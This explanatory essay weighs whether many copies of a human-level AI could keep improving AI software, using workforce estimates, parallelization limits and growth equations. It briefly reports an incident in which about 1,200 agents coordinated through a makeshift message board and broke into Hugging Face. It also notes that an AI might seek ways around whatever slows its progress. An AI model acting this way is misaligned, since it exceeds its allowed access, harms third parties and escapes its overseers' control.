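# Whether many copies of a human-level AI could keep improving AI software, and where the gains would level off

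## The argument that human-level AI could keep improving itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do some or all of the work of building better AI systems, which then help build their own successors. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when people speculated about machines far more intelligent than any person. Researchers now study a less demanding version, in which an AI starts out about as good at AI research as a human expert and a developer runs a great many copies of it to improve AI software. If each improvement strengthens the workforce that makes the next one, progress might become self-reinforcing. Some researchers think this could lead to an intelligence explosion, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into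 months or less. Others expect the gains to shrink with every round.

### Training, inference, experiments and compute

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system turns an input into an output. During training, the model processes enormous amounts of text and other data while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. A large training run can occupy a data centre for months. Running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference, and each such job takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training.

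The weights are a file that a developer can load onto many chips at once. Each running copy is an instance. Training the model is expensive but only has to happen once, whereas each human expert takes decades to train. After training, the number of instances depends on how many chips the developer has and how much calculation each instance needs.

Research also needs chips, because researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a training method will help. They usually test it by training small models with and without the change and comparing them. Both the hardware and the calculations done on it are called compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models training compute, inference compute and experimental compute separately. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among these uses, so the more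 instances it runs to think up improvements, the fewer chips it has left to test them.

AI improves through advances in hardware, which raise the quality or quantity of chips, and in software, which Chan and colleagues define to include data, algorithms, code and research processes. Both can form feedback loops. Better chips, for example, power better tools for designing chips. But the hardware loop is much slower, because new chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years, while a developer can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately. The recent debate therefore concentrates on a software-driven explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed and all the gains come from using those chips better.

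### From one ultraintelligent machine to a workforce of copies

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reasoned that a machine more intelligent than humans can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, he concluded, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same.

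The superhuman starting point matters in that chain of reasoning because a single machine exactly as clever as its makers has no obvious edge over them. But human researchers already improve AI, and machines of equal ability could do the same work with an edge in numbers and speed. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. It would be odd if a large increase in their number or speed made no difference.

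A few years earlier, Good had started the argument from a lower level of intelligence, that of an exceptional human. In Good (1962), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the machine that sets off an "explosive development in science" has roughly the inborn intelligence of "the baby Newton". Its makers educate it, teach it how it works, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good also expected such machines to exchange information so quickly that many of them could act as one, and he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Chalmers notes that the process could in principle start below human level, with any system that can design a somewhat better one, although humans are the only clear example so far.

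Other writers changed parts of the argument. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, in which human-level AIs design faster processors, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner. He also considered a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized, and perhaps coined, the term "recursive self-improvement", which he was using by 2001 according to Cunningham and colleagues. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he later recast Good's idea as a question about how fast a mind's abilities grow when it reinvests them in improving itself. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined the chain of self-improvement as starting with human-level AI. Economists then brought in models of how research effort produces new ideas.

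The September 2026 paper by Chan and 21 co-authors combines these ideas. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, companies that are trying to automate AI research. The paper's argument starts from a less capable AI than Good's did and makes fewer assumptions. Good expected the machine to become larger and Solomonoff expected it to get faster chips, but in this paper the AI improves only its software.

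### The premises

The modern argument can be set out as follows.

Premise 1: An AI system can do the tasks of AI research as well as a human expert, and cheaply enough to be worth using.

Premise 2: The compute that developers already have can run very many copies of that system.

Premise 3: The copies can find improvements to AI software without any new chips.

Premise 4: Each improvement makes the AI workforce larger, faster or abler.

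Conclusion: The workforce that looks for the next improvement is stronger than the one that found the last.

AI systems do not yet perform at expert level across all of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, but that GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at the company can finish. Cost also matters, because an AI that matched an expert but cost a thousand times as much to run would change little. Cunningham and colleagues include equal cost in their definition of automatable research.

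Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips used for training can run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that if an expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models, the copies would be equivalent to millions of top researchers or more, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ.

Human researchers have a record of finding software improvements that don't require new chips. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. But researchers made those discoveries while their stock of chips was growing very fast, and some of the discoveries may have depended on that growth.

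The last premise is nearly true by definition, since a change that didn't make the AI workforce larger, faster or more capable would hardly count as an improvement here. But it leaves out an important difference between kinds of progress.

### Efficiency, capability and who improves whom

Suppose the instances find a way to run their own model with half the compute. The developer can then run twice as many on the same chips, each as capable as before. This is an efficiency gain, which means the same work takes less compute. A capability gain lets a new system do work that no earlier system could do, or do it better than any of them could.

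Developers can turn some efficiency gains into capability gains. If a better algorithm halves the cost of training a model of a given standard, the developer can keep the savings or spend the same amount as before on a better model. This is the main reason growth models combine both kinds of gain into a single quantity, usually called software quality. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how that quantity should weigh the two. Doubling inference efficiency simply doubles the workforce, but when a model becomes more capable, someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers it is worth. They assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. The resulting number could be too low, because even a very large group of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

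In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that models tracking computational efficiency describe an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, in which the same kind of worker becomes ever more numerous, rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, since at every stage the AI workforce could also work on becoming more intelligent. That seems fair, but it means that the best-understood part of the argument leads to a vast number of human-level researchers. Getting a superhuman researcher requires the further claim that enough human-level research would work out how to build one.

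"Self-improvement" is a slightly misleading name because it suggests one program rewriting its own code. That can happen, but more often instances of the current model would write code, prepare data and test training methods for a different model that then replaces them, much as they do at AI companies now. Ord counts both as recursive self-improvement, along with cases where humans still do almost all of the work. Good noticed the difference in 1962, writing that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, but that its owners could get round this by letting it improve itself instead. The difference affects the rate of progress because a successor usually has to be trained before it can contribute anything.

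Chalmers shows that the loop needs only one ability, such as programming skill, that helps to build systems with more of that same ability. "Intelligence" doesn't have to be a single thing that rises across the board. Other abilities will grow along with the first only as far as they are connected to it, so an explosion in the ability to do AI research could leave many other abilities far behind.

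### A loop need not accelerate

If all four premises hold, the result is a feedback loop. Feedback loops are common in technology, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, and most never lead to an explosion. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow overlooks the possibility that the second improvement may be harder to find than the first. The workforce might then need to grow by a fifth to keep up the pace, when the first improvement had increased it by only a tenth.

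Chalmers calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack. More intelligent systems may not be much better designers, intelligence may have an upper limit, or returns may diminish, so that a 10% increase yields only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

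*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, frames the same issue for the software loop as a question that data might answer. It asks whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the number of chips constant, at least doubles their quality. If quality more than doubles, each round of improvement enlarges the workforce by more than the next round needs, and progress speeds up. If quality less than doubles, the loop continues but slows with each round. Economists call the number that determines the outcome the returns to research effort, and much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about its value.

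The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to suppose that machines will approach human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the claim that growth would then accelerate and keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people. Good ideas usually become harder to find as a field matures, and he thinks advocates have not given the strong evidence that such a claim needs. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics who expect fundamental constraints or diminishing returns to prevent the rapid emergence of systems beyond human control. A burst of acceleration that packed several years of progress into one and then died down would fall short of the growth Thorstad disputes, but it would still matter a great deal.

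### Runaway, steady, slowing and levelling growth

In the most dramatic outcome, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. In Yudkowsky's early sketch of the speed explosion, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then six months, then three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings happen by the end of the fourth year. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, a much stricter definition than the one in Chan's paper. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real process would reach infinity. The claim worth debating is that growth could follow such a curve for a while before something stops it.

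Steady exponential growth is less dramatic because each doubling takes as long as the last. It can still transform things, but at a predictable pace. Thorstad notes that a quantity that doubles every two years takes about twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

Growth could also slow without ever stopping. Writers on the subject often call this "fizzling out", which can confuse readers because only the rate of growth falls, while capability keeps rising. For example, successive generations of equal length might bring gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, each gain being 10% divided by the number of the generation. Progress would soon feel negligible, and capability would take about 620 generations to double for the first time, but it would eventually pass any given level.

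In Chalmers's example, the gains halve each time. The two series look alike for the first two steps, but gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on never add up to more than about 21% in total, however many generations follow and however quickly they come. Capability approaches a plateau, a level it does not pass.

A plateau can also follow any of the other kinds of growth. Chan and colleagues expect even a loop that accelerates at first to slow down eventually, because computation and physics set limits, and they say nobody is certain how much progress is possible before then. Such growth follows an S-curve, and how much the plateau matters depends on where it occurs. If the ceiling is only a little above today's systems, the acceleration will end soon after it begins. Ord observes that if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude higher, a model of runaway growth could be accurate until growth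 nears that ceiling.

Thorstad uses world population to warn how such a forecast can go wrong. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of that time it grew exponentially or faster. In 1960, a well-known model extrapolated the trend to an infinite population in 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

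## How many AI researchers could run at once, and what numbers can achieve

The claim that today's chips could run millions of AI researchers rests on a simple calculation. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of AI researchers is the number of tokens a developer's chips can generate in a day, divided by the number a model needs to do a day of a human researcher's work.

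Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run at once in the supplement to their paper. They put the company's capacity at roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. They base the tokens per researcher-day on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They think the tokens per researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

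The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, in which Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They estimated OpenAI's token output in two ways. The company had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (a standard AI chip) for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's traffic, at about 4 billion messages a day, implied around 20 trillion. These estimates agree fairly well, and the main difficulty is deciding how many tokens equal a day's work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4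 and 24 million. An older approach, which divides the available computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000.

Two rougher conversions give figures near the bottom of Chan's range. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that one H100 can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour, on tasks that models can already solve. Epoch's 480,000 chips, running day and night, would then do the work of nearly 3 million people. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes 57.6 million tokens a month per worker, about six times Chan's figure, which would give OpenAI about 3.5 million workers. Most ways of counting therefore give a figure in the millions, though all of these token and chip conversions are based on work that AI can already do.

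### Whether an expert would cost more to run

Chan's estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much compute to run as today's systems. If it needed a hundred times as much for each day's work, there would be 200,000 researchers instead of 20 million. If it needed a thousand times as much, there would be 20,000, only about twice the 10,000 or so people, including non-researchers, that Epoch thinks the frontier companies employ.

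The cost may be higher, for several reasons. An expert-level model might be larger, or might write far more tokens before settling on an answer. On long projects, a model must also keep consulting a long record of its earlier work, and Epoch notes that the speed of the chips' memory then tends to limit output. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has proposed tracking the "expenditure horizon" of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. This horizon is the budget at which human researchers become better value than the agents. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent could be better value than humans for the first few gains but not for later ones, in which case token counts from eight-hour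 tasks would understate the cost of serious research.

The price of a given level of AI performance has also dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. At that rate, a hundredfold cost premium would disappear in less than two years. But some of the drop comes from better chips, which can't be assumed in a software-driven explosion, and the trend covers levels of performance that some system has already reached. The first expert-level AI could be expensive and then quickly become cheap, so the workforce might start well below 20 million and then grow very fast.

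The calculation also includes chips that currently serve customers. A company that used all of them to run AI researchers would lose the revenue they earn, and the researchers would still need other chips for their experiments.

### More copies, faster copies and better copies

The figure of 20 million researchers counts the researcher-days of work the chips can do in one calendar day, not the number of instances running at once. An instance doesn't have to stop after eight hours. The worker in *How Many Digital Employees* writes about 100 tokens a second. At that speed, an instance writes 500,000 tokens, or one researcher-day of work, in under an hour and a half, and does about 17 researcher-days of work every 24 hours. OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens would then come from roughly 1.2 million instances, assuming none of them had to wait for an experiment to finish.

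The difference between running instances faster and running more of them matters when one piece of work depends on another. Suppose a researcher has to solve ten problems, and each one needs the answer to the one before. An instance that works 17 times as fast as a person will finish in a seventeenth of the time, but 17 instances working at human speed will take as long as one, because 16 of them will have nothing useful to do.

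A better researcher can contribute something that more or faster researchers can't easily replace, such as seeing which of a hundred experiments is worth running. Researchers often call this skill research taste. *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, a July 2026 paper by the economist Philip Trammell, focuses on the number of researchers, but in his summary of it, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he expects AI systems to develop better taste much more quickly than humans can. Efficiency gains, by contrast, increase the number of AI researchers that can run at once, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likens them to population growth for AI labour.

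### What a hundred times as many researchers would produce

Chan and colleagues expect that, under full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

A workforce a hundred times larger will probably not make progress a hundred times as fast, because some of the newcomers will try ideas that others are already trying, and some will have to wait for results. Growth models represent this with a number called the duplication exponent, written λ (lambda). All else being equal, research output in a given period is proportional to L raised to the power λ, where L is the total amount of research labour. A hundred times as many researchers would produce a hundred times the output if λ were 1, but only ten times the output if λ were 0.5. At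 0.5, output rises with the square root of the workforce, so doubling the workforce adds about 41%. A value above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 for research across the whole economy. If the same value held for AI research, increasing the number of researchers 2,000-fold, from 10,000 to 20 million, would raise output about 300-fold. At λ = 0.5, output would rise about 45-fold. A lower λ also makes uncertainty about the size of the workforce matter less. Chan's highest estimate is a hundred times the lowest, but at λ = 0.5 the larger workforce would produce only ten times as much as the smaller one.

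These examples assume that λ stays constant across an enormous jump in numbers, which seems doubtful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers would first share out the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving later additions with work that is harder to split. Chan and colleagues point out that historical tests of these models cover growth of a few percent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion would involve. A constant λ above zero would also mean that enough researchers could achieve any speed of progress, even though some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

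### Work that has to be done in order

A rule from computer design, Amdahl's law, shows what sequential work does to a project. If a fraction f of the work can go S times faster, and the rest can't go any faster at all, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S).

Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 days. Ninety days of the work can be split among any number of people, and the other ten days have to be done in order. Ten researchers would finish in 19 days, a hundred in just under 11, and a million in ten days and about eight seconds. Adding researchers can never make the project more than ten times as fast, because the ten days that can't be split are a tenth of the original 100.

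| Increase in researchers | Output at λ = 0.75 | Output at λ = 0.5 | Speed-up when 10% is sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 3.2 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 32 times | 10 times | 9.2 times |
| 2,000 times | about 300 times | 45 times | just under 10 times |
| 1 million times | about 32,000 times | 1,000 times | just under 10 times |

For small increases in the number of researchers, the sequential project gains more than it would under λ = 0.5. As the number grows large, output under a constant λ keeps rising, but the project barely gets any faster.

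In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the same formula to science as a whole and calculates that if AI made 40% of scientific work 90 times faster, science would go only about 65% faster. He admits that the analysis is simplistic, and it leaves out some important possibilities. The sequential share can change. If the ten days in the example are spent thinking, instances that think ten times as fast will finish in one day, but if they are spent on a training run, faster thinking won't help until somebody finds a way to shorten the run. A large workforce can also start many projects at once, so the limit on one project needn't limit the total amount of research. That limit matters more in recursive self-improvement, where each round of work depends on the results of the last.

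### Trammell's moving ceiling

Trammell tries to build this kind of limit into a growth model, starting from the difference between making goods and making discoveries. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output by doing the same thing twice. But if two research teams do the same work, they discover the same algorithm, and the second discovery is practically worthless. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time, and combine the results.

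Existing models make some allowance for crowding. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, for example, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume diminishing returns to parallel labour. Trammell objects that the standard models put no upper limit on what enough researchers could achieve at a given moment. He imagines a team trying to raise productivity at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. With a good enough simulator of the production line, they could run many of those tests in parallel.

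Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools that let many researchers work at once. In his model, effective research input is limited by whichever is scarcer: the researchers and their equipment, or this technology. Suppose, for illustration, that a company could run 20 million AI researchers but its tools could keep only 50,000 usefully busy. The others would add nothing until the tools improved. Trammell thinks that historically the tools have improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint. Automation could reverse that by making researchers plentiful very suddenly.

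The outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology raises the ceiling. If the technology improves at least as quickly as effective research inputs grow, the ordinary models still hold. If it improves more slowly than those inputs but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

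This limits what we can infer from historical data. If the quality of AI algorithms has grown more slowly than research inputs, both Trammell's model and the conventional one predict no explosion on fixed inputs. If quality has grown faster, the conventional model predicts an explosion, but in Trammell's the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, which he says researchers have barely studied. He still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. His main argument is that the usual evidence for one, and especially for its timing, is incomplete.

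He identifies two obstacles within AI research. One is the serial depth of experiments. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once without making each run shorter. A developer couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, either. Even if each number in a 10-trillion-number model could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the storage needed to hold them.

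The other obstacle is coordination. A million AI researchers have to choose plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Better tools can help. Trammell gives the example of agent teams, which Anthropic has developed. *Adaptive parallel reasoning* (Xie and Lian, 2026) surveys methods that let a single model decide when to split a problem into parts and how many parts to work on at once; Lian co-led the development of one of these methods. But increasing the number of researchers who can work together is itself a research problem, so progress on it could run into the same limits.

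### What copies can do that human teams can't

AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. Each new instance can start with the same knowledge and notes as an existing one, so a company doesn't have to recruit or train it. Instances can share code and experiment logs directly, and they presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. There would still be a limit, though, and a workforce that keeps doubling would eventually reach it.

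Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw in an experiment. If twenty reviewers make independent errors, there is an 88% chance that at least one will notice it. If all twenty always notice and miss the same things, the chance stays at 10%. Real copies would fall somewhere in between because their answers vary from run to run, but Trammell considers their lack of diversity a severe limitation today. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

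The NanoGPT speedrun offers a small example of what a different kind of researcher can contribute. An AI system called Station found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that the human contributors had missed for months. But thousands of copies of Station might share some other blind spot. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because an artificial neural network is much easier to alter than a brain. That is plausible, but it would take deliberate work beyond starting more copies.

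### Measurements of agents working in parallel

Trammell proposes an experiment that would test much of this. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period, and see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. They would need to design it carefully, because larger groups also get further into the problem and reach harder questions, and the resulting slowdown could be mistaken for crowding.

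In an April review of the contest, METR (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had run agents at scale on this kind of task, and called the cost curve at high budgets essentially unknown. There is more evidence from human contributors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 successive records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. METR attributes roughly 21-fold of that to shallow or moderate ideas, such as adjusting settings or adapting known techniques. This gives some support to the view that adding researchers helps, since a large workforce could search for such changes without exceptional talent. But the record leaves out every failed attempt, and some gains depended on other people's work. One 30% improvement, for example, had to wait for the release of a new software library.

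The most direct comparison of parallel with sequential work comes from ordinary programming. *Claim Plane* (2026) tested coding agents on 30 pairs of tasks, with three random seeds. When the agents worked in parallel without restrictions, their changes interfered with each other. Making agents claim parts of the code before writing to them more than doubled the share of pairs that passed, and matched the results of always working one at a time. But this system made the agents take turns in nearly every run, even when their work didn't conflict, so it lost most of the speed expected from parallel work. A more flexible version allowed more parallel work, but it blocked more than half of the runs because agents tried to change parts of the code that they hadn't declared. A test this small can't settle how a million AI researchers would fare, but it shows that coordination can fail even among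 very few agents.

Larger groups can organise themselves to some extent. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 isolated agents to work on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There is no smaller group to compare them with, because this was not an experiment.

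Sharing what the agents learn has proved harder than copying files. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) observes that most automated research systems treat each attempt as nearly self-contained. Their logs record what happened but don't establish which change produced an improvement, so agents keep relearning the same lessons during long research campaigns. The system in *Praxist* tries to turn experimental results into organised findings that later attempts can use. *GitSwarm* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a shared repository where AI workers save their experiments for others to build on. It reports improvements on research tasks lasting several hours, but cautions that these don't establish how much the workers benefited from each other's discoveries.

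## What growth equations say about runaway, steady and levelling growth

The duplication exponent λ relates the size of a workforce to its output. A model of recursive self-improvement also has to account for how improvements get harder to find and how each one strengthens the workforce. Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain the growth of technology.

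### The standard model

Let A stand for software quality and L for research labour. The expression dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising at a given moment. In Jones's model,

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher, and β (beta) is the difficulty exponent. Dividing both sides by A makes the role of β easier to see, because the left-hand side becomes the growth rate:

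(dA/dt) / A = δ L^λ / A^β.

If the workforce stays the same size, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β every time A doubles. The growth rate halves if β is 1, drops by about 29% if β is 0.5, and stays the same if β is 0.

Human organisations can make up for rising difficulty by hiring. The growth rate stays constant if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, in which case software quality grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, r, and try to estimate it from past research. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, r is 0.5, and the workforce has to quadruple each time software quality doubles.

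Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling software quality doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, L is proportional to A. Replacing L^λ with a constant times A^λ gives

dA/dt = c A^λ A^(1−β) = c A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β.

The constant c includes δ and the amount of compute. The growth exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is also when r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, so his values of r aren't comparable with other people's, although the threshold is 1 for both.)

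Cunningham and colleagues replace the assumption that L is proportional to A with a more general approach. For each link in the loop, they take the percentage change produced by a 1% change in the previous link, then multiply these numbers together. If a 1% improvement in software strengthens the research workforce by only 0.5%, r has to exceed 2 before growth accelerates. If the same improvement also makes each AI researcher more able, the workforce might strengthen by more than 1%, and growth could then accelerate even with r below 1.

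### Growth below, at and above the threshold

Starting from A = 1, the equation has the solution

A = [1 + (1 − p)ct]^(1/(1−p)) when p is not 1, and A = e^(ct) when p is 1.

The table gives software quality for c = 1 per year, an initial pace of about 2.7-fold a year. This is a little faster than the historical rate for GPT-2-level training. The second column gives the r that corresponds to each p if λ is 0.5.

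| p | r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 1.25 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | infinite at year 10 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 3.2 | 16 | infinite at year 4 | no value |

At p = 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. Economists call this a knife-edge case because growth stops being exponential if p changes even slightly. When p is 1.25, each doubling takes about 16% less time than the one before. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant percentage, their sum is finite, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is hyperbolic growth, and the point in time where the curve becomes infinite is a mathematical singularity.

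When p is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. The growth rate falls to 17% a year after ten years and 9% after twenty, but by then software quality is 121 times its starting level. Quality keeps growing without limit. This is also true when p = 0, where quality rises in a straight line, and even when p is negative.

"Fizzling out" therefore covers some very different outcomes. Software quality grows a millionfold in about 14 years at p = 1, in 30 years at p = 0.9, and in 2,000 years at p = 0.5. A loop that slows down can still be far more productive than no loop. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, which gives p = 0.9, the automated workforce makes the millionfold improvement in 30 years. A human workforce of constant size starting at the same pace would need about 6,600 years.

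### Where a plateau comes from

The standard model can't produce a plateau for any value of p, because cA^p stays above zero however large A becomes. Ord points out that this follows from the simple form of the equation. The model is therefore not evidence that software has no ceiling.

A plateau needs a term that reduces growth to zero at some level K. The simplest example is the logistic equation,

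dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

which produces an S-curve. While A is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At a tenth of K the growth rate is 10% lower than it was at the start, and at half of K it is 50% lower. If k is 1 per year and K is 1,000 times the starting level, A reaches half its ceiling in about seven years. A ceiling a thousand times higher would postpone the halfway point by only seven more years, because exponential growth covers a factor of a thousand that quickly.

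The same bracket can limit hyperbolic growth. In dA/dt = cA^p(1 − A/K), the proportional growth rate rises until A reaches K(p − 1)/p and then falls. With p = 1.25, it peaks when A is a fifth of the ceiling, K. Software quality would still grow fivefold from there, but at a falling proportional rate, so a slowdown can begin long before a plateau.

The value of p can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could cause "growth spurts" that don't last. For instance, if a kernel, the low-level program that carries out calculations on a chip, already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, it can at most become twice as efficient. Similarly, if two necessary steps each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that step becomes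 free.

### Loop gain

There is a simpler way to think about the threshold. Suppose that someone outside the loop makes one unit of improvement, and the strengthened AI workforce uses it to find g further units. Those lead to g² more, then g³, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

With a loop gain of 0.5, one unit of improvement grows to a total of 2 units, and with a loop gain of 0.9 it grows to 10. If the loop gain is 1 or more, the total has no limit. In Chalmers's series, each generation improves half as much as the one before. That is a loop gain of 0.5 with no further help from outside, so the total levels off.

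In the standard model, the loop gain is r. To see why, suppose the stock of chips grows at a steady rate. If better software doesn't enlarge the workforce, research labour grows as fast as the chips, and software quality eventually grows r times as fast. If better software does enlarge the workforce, research labour grows at the combined rate of chips and software, and the long-run growth rate of software is 1/(1 − r) times as high. With r = 0.5 and chips doubling every year, software quality would grow 1.4-fold a year without the feedback and twofold with it. So a loop below the threshold could speed up AI progress considerably while the stock of chips kept growing, but it would slow down if the stock were fixed.

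*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the threshold with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The loop gain corresponds to k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. While k was below 1, the number of neutrons rose after each step and then levelled off. After the final step, k was 1.0006, and the number doubled every two minutes until the team stopped the reaction.

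The doubling took as long as two minutes only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. Without them, k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the neutrons released immediately had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. A chain reaction grows when k is above 1, but how fast it grows depends heavily on the delay. Yudkowsky says he doesn't intend the pile as an argument by analogy, and he notes that an AI, unlike uranium held in check by a control rod, might look for ways around whatever was slowing its progress.

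Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines the threshold and the delay in one model. His "recursive reproduction number" is χa/σ, where a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, a small improvement has growing effects in later development cycles. In the standard model, with the logarithm of A as the measure of progress, this ratio equals λ/β, or r.

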